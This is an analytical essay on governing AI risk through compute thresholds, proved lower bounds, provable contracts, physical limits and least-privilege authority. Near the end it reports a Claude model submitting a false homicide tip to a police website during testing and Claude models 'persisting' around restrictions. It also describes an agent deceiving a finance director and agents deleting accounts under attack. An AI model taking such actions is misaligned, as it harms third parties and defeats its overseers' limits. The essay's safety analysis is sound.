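Governments use compute mainly to decide which AI models deserve attention. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes the best-known example, Article 51(2) of the European Union's AI Act. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a general-purpose model, the law presumes the model may pose "systemic risk." The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

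The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A model kept in-house may still be subject to the rules, according to Andrš (2026) in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

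None of this forbids anyone from training a model at or above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a model below it may still be dangerous.

In 2024, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues made the general case for regulating compute. Large AI projects need so many chips that outsiders can detect them, a government can deny chips to particular users, and anyone can count chips. Very few companies make the most advanced chips, which gives governments a convenient place to intervene. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and hard to track.

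In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend a narrower use of thresholds, as an initial filter. More training compute has tended to produce more capable models, and developers can estimate the total before training begins, when there is no model to test. A high threshold also spares most small developers the cost of compliance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* accepts this use but warns against using compute alone to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable.

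Sara Hooker argued the opposite in 2024. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her, fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk," because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. This is a strong objection to a threshold that nobody updates. It is weaker against Heim and Koessler's proposal, since a filter can be useful despite some mistakes, and they discuss how to update it. The objection would be much more serious for a guarantee, which can't miss even one dangerous model.

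### How fast the cost of an ability falls

A compute limit can rule out a dangerous ability only if it is below the minimum number of operations the ability requires. Evidence suggests that the number of operations used by the best known method falls quickly.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that training an image-recognition program to match AlexNet took one forty-fourth as many operations in 2019 as in 2012, when AlexNet was developed. Efficiency therefore improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

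Recent estimates for language models are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, C, for each model. They then used the equation

C = k ln F + b,

where F is the number of training operations, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods. On average, k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep C the same while b rises by that amount, ln F has to fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77. Since e^1.77 is about 5.9, the compute needed for a given score falls roughly sixfold each year.

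Suppose an ability now takes 10²⁶ operations to train. If that number fell sixfold each year, it would reach 10²⁵ in a little over 15 months and about 1.3 × 10²² in five years. One of the chips in the earlier example could perform that many operations in about a year, so a government that wanted to keep the ability out of reach would have to control individual chips.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got anything from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, depending on which family of Meta's models they used. At fiftyfold, the drop from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would take seven months. The sixfold figure is also based on average scores on tests of general ability, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or slower.

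Another difficulty is that some improvements help mainly in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. Measuring progress in the largest runs would then overstate how quickly someone with much less compute could catch up. Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test for this, so the five-year calculation in particular may be too pessimistic.

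Still, recent disclosures suggest that compute thresholds are out of date. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, states that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ as a starting threshold in SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, but has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the lower threshold would probably bring in more models from Anthropic than from most competitors.

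David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations would impose costs on smaller developers and favor rich laboratories. He also puts leading models near 10²⁷ operations, as EconoTimes reports in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That figure does not fit most of the 2026 Claude models well, though a few of the strongest may have used much more compute than the rest.

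*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls the same disclosure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that would slow AI by monitoring large groups of chips, because groups too small to monitor could soon train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He guesses that matching Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would take about 10²⁶ operations even with the latest methods. If he is right, monitoring could still delay dangerous models, but each improvement in training would require a new estimate.

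Regulators could instead count *effective compute*, which adjusts operations for better algorithms. If new methods are six times as efficient, each operation counts as six. This would keep the threshold up to date, but it would lose much of the advantage of counting operations, which is that regulators can do it by inspecting machines. They would have to estimate efficiency by comparing models, and Ho and colleagues found such estimates uncertain.

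The fall in compute use doesn't show that the minimum needed is falling. That minimum may always have been far below what anyone used, just as breaking HAWK took less work than cryptographers had estimated.

### Compute spent outside the training run

A training total also leaves out the compute used to run a model after training. A model with 200 billion parameters performs about 400 billion operations for each token it writes, and it often does better if it writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Trying a problem many times also helps when someone can recognize a correct solution. If a model solves a problem in 1 percent of independent attempts, it has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts.

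Regulators could add a limit on use, but hardware and software keep changing how much work a given amount of compute can do. Epoch AI estimates in *Data Insights* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its compute capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

The starting point also matters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that developers can train a small model to imitate a larger one at much lower cost, and that adjusting a finished model for a new purpose typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. A machine with a budget of 90 joules can't lift a kilogram from the ground to a height of 10 meters, but it can if the kilogram starts at 9 meters. Similarly, once a developer publishes a capable model, nobody else has to repeat its training, so the minimum compute needed to cause a harm depends on the models that people can already download.

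The stages of training also contribute differently to a model's capabilities. After pretraining, the first stage, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were nearly equal at predicting text. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards a model for doing tasks well. Kaplan warns that limiting pretraining alone could encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks.

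Another option is to limit only the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable, leaving them free to use the rest for safety research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to draw this line. They accept that the boundaries are fuzzy and would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. This over-approximation is sensible, but the inspector has to judge what an experiment is for, which can't be determined by counting operations.

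### A proved minimum for multiplying matrices

A compute budget would work like conservation of energy only if someone proved a *lower bound*, a minimum number of operations that every possible method needs. Such proofs exist, and one of the most impressive is just weeks old.

A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns by the ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying it repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices reduces the number of multiplications to about n^2.81. By 2024 other researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many expected the minimum to be 2, which is the lowest possible exponent because any method has to produce all n² entries of the answer.

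In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains both halves of the result. A method published in October shows that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable, and the November proof shows that no method can do better. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, gives an explicit version of the October method. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports an independent rebuild of the computer-checked proof, which passed two separate checkers.

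The argument for the lower bound works like Feynman's argument about lifting machines, in which a machine that beat the reversible one would make perpetual motion possible. Suppose some algorithm had an exponent below 9/4. Using it repeatedly would shrink a certain kind of network, which tests whether all the items in a list are different, until the network was smaller than a separate theorem allows. So no such algorithm exists, even among those nobody has thought of.

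The result also shows that, for every n, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, that is 500 million. A limit of 400 million would therefore rule out the task, whatever algorithms people or AI systems invent later.

The theorem doesn't set a minimum amount of compute for training or running an AI model, even though most of the operations in today's models go toward multiplying matrices. It covers exact methods that work for every pair of matrices and use only ordinary arithmetic. But a model can tolerate small errors, and its designers can fill its matrices with zeros and skip the corresponding multiplications. They could also build a model that doesn't multiply matrices at all. To prove that an ability needs a certain amount of compute, one would have to define the ability as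 exactly as mathematicians define a product of matrices, then show that no program could have it with less.

Some security limits do rest on a minimum of this kind. If a bank assigns a random four-digit PIN and blocks the card after three wrong guesses, a thief who knows nothing about the PIN has a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. A faster computer doesn't help, because the bank limits the number of guesses rather than the amount of computation.

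No useful limit on compute can rule out deception. If a buyer asks a chatbot whether a used car has ever been in a crash, the chatbot can answer "no" in a single token. For a model with 200 billion parameters, that takes about 400 billion operations, whether the answer is true or false. A limit low enough to prevent the lie would also prevent the honest answer.

An elaborate deception may take more compute than honesty, because the liar has to keep a false story consistent over many conversations. But nobody has proved a minimum amount of extra compute, and some lies are short. A dishonest car seller, for example, may need only one word to deceive a buyer.

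## Limiting what an AI is permitted to do

A developer can also limit an AI system's *authority*, the set of actions it is able and permitted to carry out. A cash machine, for example, pays out no more than the account allows, whatever the customer wants the money for. A limit on authority can prevent harms that take very little computing, such as deleting a file, because it restricts what the system can change rather than how much it can calculate.

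### Hardware that demands a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, propose hardware that runs a program only after checking a proof that the program obeys rules people have written. Anyone, including an AI that nobody trusts, can write the program and the proof. The proposal builds on *proof-carrying code*, which the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s.

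A proof can be extremely hard to find but is easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for general mathematical proofs that is only 300 lines long. People who rely on the system therefore have to trust the rules, the checker and the hardware, but not the AI.

A *provable contract* extends this to physical devices. Secure hardware in a drone, a laboratory machine or a lock checks that an action follows the rules before the device carries it out. Other contracts govern how people may change the rules, for example by a vote.

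Tegmark and Omohundro write that such hardware can't run forbidden code "anymore than our physical universe can operate a perpetual motion machine." The reasoning does have the same form as a conservation law, because "every program that has run so far had a valid proof" is true when the machine is new, and each permitted step keeps it true. But a provable contract applies only to hardware that contains it, while conservation of energy applies to every machine, including one built in secret. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want a global standard that all makers of powerful hardware must follow. They also want chips to erase their secret keys when they detect tampering, though they accept that a determined attacker can probably destroy any device.

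They argue that only proof can guarantee control. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A very capable AI might find that way. This is right in principle for a fully described machine, but the shortest proof may be far too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one doesn't show that the machine is unsafe.

In 2023, finding proofs looked like one of the main obstacles. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to remove it, and results such as the AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication suggest they were right. Writing the rules remains hard. Tegmark and Omohundro note that "nobody can gain access without valid credentials" is easy to state formally, but they also want to be able to require that an AI never lies, which is much harder because it depends on beliefs.

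### Proofs about the physical world

A proof applies to a mathematical description, which may not match what it describes. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used proof tools on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tools could rule out certain programming errors, but not a torn parachute or a broken transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

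The gap is much wider in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that DNA synthesis machines, which build DNA to order, should run only when given a proof of safety. To prove that a new virus is harmless, someone would have to predict what it does inside a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation of one unusually simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a simulation would also need detailed data about their starting state. Even with a valid proof, a buyer would have to inspect the physical machine to check that it was the one the proof described.

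Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, raises similar objections in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says the DNA proposal would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology." More generally, he argues that even after proving an AI is safe according to a model of the world, someone still has to show that the model is accurate. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He also thinks even a small language model has far too many weights for verification tools to handle.

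The point about weights barely weakens Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, because they don't expect the verified programs to be neural networks. They would use a network to discover a method, then have AI turn the method into ordinary code. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code could compete with machine learning at what it does best. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance, but they give no example of a large model converted this way.

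Omohundro replies to such objections that engineers can design systems whose safety is provable, rather than verify whatever systems happen to exist, so the halting problem needn't stop them. He adds that physicists know the laws that govern everyday matter and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models. His main aim is to protect infrastructure, such as software, cryptographic keys and chips, from specified kinds of attack.

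This is a good answer for a lock or a chip, which engineers can keep simple. It is much less convincing for the human body, which nobody designed. Knowing the laws of physics doesn't help much if nobody can use them to calculate what a virus will do to a patient.

A synthesis machine could instead come with a proof that it never makes any sequence on a fixed list. That proof would require comparing strings of letters rather than simulating a body. But like a chatbot's list of forbidden questions, the list would not protect against dangers nobody had thought to include.

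Similarly, it is easier to prove that outsiders can't break into a program than that the program will never damage anything outside it. The second proof would need a description of every system the program might contact, including undiscovered faults. Restricting the program's authority makes that proof easier. If the program can contact only one server, the proof needs a description of only that server.

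### Speed, force and reach

Some physical limits hold without any proof about software. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) proposes hardware that limits a robot's speed, force and reach. Young compares these limits to a circuit breaker, which trips when the current is too high, whatever the cause. Young thinks any specification of harm is incomplete, so the limits are meant to contain the damage in cases the specification misses. The proposal is still a research plan, and one suggested next step is to find out which safety limits existing robots' hardware can enforce.

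Suppose a 20-kilogram robot has gears that can't drive it faster than half a meter a second and a battery that lasts 20 minutes. On level ground, it can travel at most 600 meters on one charge, so it can't run into anyone a kilometer away. At top speed it has 2.5 joules of kinetic energy, about as much as a one-kilogram bag of sugar that has fallen 25 centimeters. These limits hold even if an attacker replaces all the robot's software.

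Physical limits on a robot exclude only harms that need more speed, force or distance than the robot has. A hospital robot that moves slowly and gently can still bring a patient the wrong pills. A chatbot has no motors, so the only physical thing to limit is the computer it runs on.

### Staying within what the user granted

For software agents, Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, propose a limit on authority itself. Let A be the authority that a user has granted, and let auth(a) be the authority that an action a exercises. The action shows *restraint* if

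auth(a) ⊆ A,

which means that everything in auth(a) is also in A. For example, suppose a user asks an agent to tidy one folder. Using a tool that works only in that folder satisfies the condition. Using a tool with power over the whole account violates it, even if the agent happens to change the same files.

On this view, restraint is necessary for safety but not sufficient. Li and Zhao also require that the action accomplish what the user intended and that it not follow an attacker's instructions. An agent could stay within its permissions and still fail either requirement, for example by deleting the wrong file in a folder it is allowed to modify.

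Developers usually test whether an agent refuses malicious requests and complies with harmless ones. These tests can't detect a lack of restraint, because an agent that tidies a folder with an overly powerful tool has still complied with a harmless request. Li and Zhao cite an earlier study in which AI models used no more authority than necessary on fewer than 15 percent of requests. The models were not under attack, had no special safety training, and declined to act less than 1.5 percent of the time. One reason they used too much authority is that narrow tools require details, such as which folder to use, that broad tools often don't need.

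In another study that Li and Zhao cite, agents trained to reject suspicious instructions failed at the first step on 47 to 77 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 3 percent for the original model. Yet in one kind of attack, a trained model deleted user accounts 78 percent of the time, although the original model refused.

Li and Zhao conclude that training can't make an agent's actions safe, because the model never sees which permissions the user has granted. Like the Owner-Harm proposition, this argument relies on the fact that a system can't act on information it doesn't have. But a user can write the permissions into the instructions, and training could then make the model better at respecting them. The experiments show only that some kinds of training work badly, not that all kinds must.

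They also contrast actions with text, and say that the harm a text can do depends only on its words. That is doubtful, since the same explanation can help a novice a lot and an expert not at all.

Their remedy is *least privilege*, an old principle of computer security that each program should have only the authority it needs. This remedy doesn't depend on either claim. A separate program, the monitor, holds the grant A and checks each action before it takes effect. It can allow the action, reduce its scope or refer it to a person. If the monitor works, "every action carried out so far was within A" is an invariant, and it holds for any AI model, including one that is trying to cause harm.

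The guarantee depends on how well A is specified. In the earlier example of the dismissed accountant, the monitor would let the email through unless the firm had removed her from the grant. Li and Zhao list specifying A for open-ended tasks as an unsolved problem.

### Money and permissions

Money behaves a lot like energy. Suppose ten agents each have a prepaid card with $100 on it and no way to get more from outside the group. Together they can spend at most $1,000, whatever they intend. If one agent gives another $30, its balance falls by $30, so transfers leave the total unchanged, and purchases only reduce it. The agents can't buy a $1,500 laptop even if they pool their money.

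The cap would fail if an agent could create new agents that each came with a fresh $100, so the money for a new agent has to come out of its creator's balance. Agents could also cause losses larger than the cap without breaking it, because it limits only spending. For example, an agent with permission to manage bookings could cancel a nonrefundable $5,000 holiday without spending anything.

The number of permissions is not conserved, because people can copy them. If Ann lets an agent read a file, she can still read it herself, and the agent may be able to pass the permission on to a hundred others.

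That doesn't rule out a guarantee, since an invariant need not be a number. If every agent can pass on only permissions it already has, then its helpers, their helpers and so on all stay within the original grant. But a permission with a numerical limit has to be divided among the helpers. If an agent that may send 10 emails a day gives the same permission to 100 helpers, each helper stays within the original limit, but together they can send 1,000 a day.

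### Whether a right can spread

Computer scientists have studied the spread of permissions since the 1970s. The usual starting point is Butler Lampson's *access matrix*, a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing that it might use:

| | Sales report | Payroll file |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | own, read, write | read |
| Agent | read | |

A set of rules specifies how the table can change. Suppose the only rule is that the owner of a file may let others read it. Ann doesn't own the payroll file, so she can't let the agent read it. If a second rule lets anyone who can read a file share it, Ann can let the agent read the payroll file as long as she can read it herself.

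In this small example the answer is obvious. But in 1976, Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every table and every set of rules.

The proof uses the table to simulate a computer. Each user stands for one square of a tape on which a simple machine reads and writes symbols, and the rights in the user's row record the symbol on that square. The rules for changing the table copy the machine's moves, and creating a new user adds another square of tape. One further rule grants a particular right only once the machine has halted. An algorithm that could always tell whether this right would spread could therefore solve the halting problem.

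As with Rice's theorem, designers can still choose rules that are easier to analyze. If nobody can create new users or files, the table has only finitely many possible contents, so a checker can in principle go through them all. The question is also decidable if each command makes only one change to the table.

Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder developed the *take-grant model* around the same time, and it makes the question quick to answer. If Ann has a "take" right over Ben, she can copy any right he has. If she has a "grant" right over him, she can give him any right she has. Participants can also give up rights and create new participants, over which they have full rights.

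In the simplest version, every participant can act. A right can spread from one participant to another exactly when a chain of take and grant rights links them, regardless of the direction of those rights. Suppose Ann can take rights from Ben, and Ben wants to read a file that only Ann can read. Ben can't take rights from Ann, but they can cooperate. Ben creates a new participant, Cleo, and can take rights from her and grant rights to her. Ann takes from Ben the right to grant rights to Cleo, then grants Cleo the right to read the file. Ben then takes that right from Cleo.

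The guarantee comes from the invariant that two groups of participants with no link between them can never become linked. This holds because every new take or grant right either links participants who were already linked through others or links a new participant to its creator. A computer can find the groups in time proportional to the size of the network. If a company's research agents and its payment agent are in separate groups, the research agents can never get the right to make payments.

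Agents that don't have the right to make a payment might still be able to cause one. If the payment agent reads their reports, a false report could lead it to pay the wrong supplier. The theorem covers which agents can hold a right, but not how one agent might persuade another to use it.

*Object-capability* systems build a similar restriction into a programming language or operating system. A *capability* is a reference to something that also allows whoever holds it to use that thing. Programs can share capabilities but can't forge them. A program can have a capability only if

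- it had the capability when the system started;
- it created the thing in question;
- its own creator gave it the capability;
- another program that already had the capability, and could already communicate with it, passed it on.

New access therefore comes only from existing access. On most computers, a program that counts words can open any file that its user can open. In an object-capability system, the user can give the program access to only one document. The program then can't read the user's diary or send the document over the internet, because it has no capability for either. The user can also give it a weaker capability, such as one that allows reading but not writing, or one that the user can cancel later.

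This would suit AI agents well, since they often create other agents to help them. Li and Zhao list how a grant should pass to such helpers as another open problem. Object capabilities solve part of it by preventing helpers from getting access that nobody gave them. Someone still has to decide which capabilities the first agent needs.

### A false tip to the police

Recent incidents show how difficult that decision can be. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

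In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, 2026, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page didn't contain a description. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, and they called the delay "unacceptable."

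The testers had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but Anthropic acknowledges that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions." So whether Claude exceeded its authority depends on how A is defined. The tip was arguably within A if A included everything the instructions didn't forbid. It was outside A if A included only what the testers would have approved, but a monitor couldn't have checked that without a list of what they would approve.

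Either way, sending the tip took only ordinary web access. An agent needs the same access to reserve a restaurant table, and a real witness would have used the same form. Unlike a list of prohibitions, a list of permitted actions also blocks anything its author didn't think of. A rule that allowed Claude to read pages but not submit forms would have prevented this tip. It wouldn't have prevented every unwanted change, because on some websites opening a link can, for example, cancel a subscription.

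Written instructions may not be enough even when they cover the case. Fortune reports that in a separate incident, a Claude model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic says most of the incidents were forms of "persistence," its term for Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. This supports Li and Zhao's case for enforcing limits outside the model.

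In response, Anthropic is changing how it trains Claude, to make such behavior less likely. It has also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches it. Only the second measure works like a conservation law, because a model with no connection to the police website can't send it a tip even if it tries, as long as the isolation holds.

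This is another over-approximation, because it also blocks harmless browsing. Anthropic can probably accept that in tests, since many could use saved copies of webpages. But the restriction would make an agent useless to a customer who wants it to book flights.

### Harms that fit inside a useful grant

A limit on authority can forbid a harm only if the system can do its job without the authority that the harm requires. The following examples show one harm that is impossible with the least authority the job requires and one that is still possible.

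| Task | Smallest useful grant | A harm it excludes | A harm it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Showing text to the user | Deleting the user's files | Lying to the user |
| Summarizing contracts | Reading one folder and showing text to the user | Emailing a contract to a competitor | Leaving out a costly clause |
| Buying office supplies | Spending up to $100 at one shop | Buying a $1,500 laptop | Spending $100 on ink for the wrong printer |
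| Moving boxes | Carrying boxes slowly around one warehouse | Leaving the warehouse | Stacking boxes so that they fall later |

A lie is the clearest example of a harm that an AI can do within its permissions. A chatbot is useless without permission to show text to its user, and a false answer needs the same permission as a true one. In Li and Zhao's notation, auth(a) is the same for both, so no choice of A can allow one and forbid the other. They could forbid the lie only through their other two requirements, which depend on what the user intended and where the chatbot's instructions came from.

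Limiting an AI's permissions can prevent some kinds of help with weapons but not others. A chatbot that can't place orders can't buy materials, and a synthesis machine can be set to reject listed sequences no matter who requests them. But a chatbot that is allowed to produce text can explain how to do something dangerous without exceeding its permissions.

An agent can also use another person's authority by lying to them. Suppose an agent is allowed to spend up to $100, and the finance director it works for can approve payments of up to $1 million. If the agent tells her that a false invoice is genuine and she pays it, the firm can lose up to $1 million even though the agent has spent nothing. No cap on the agent's spending would prevent this. The firm could limit the damage from such a lie by requiring every large invoice to match an order that someone other than the agent has already approved.
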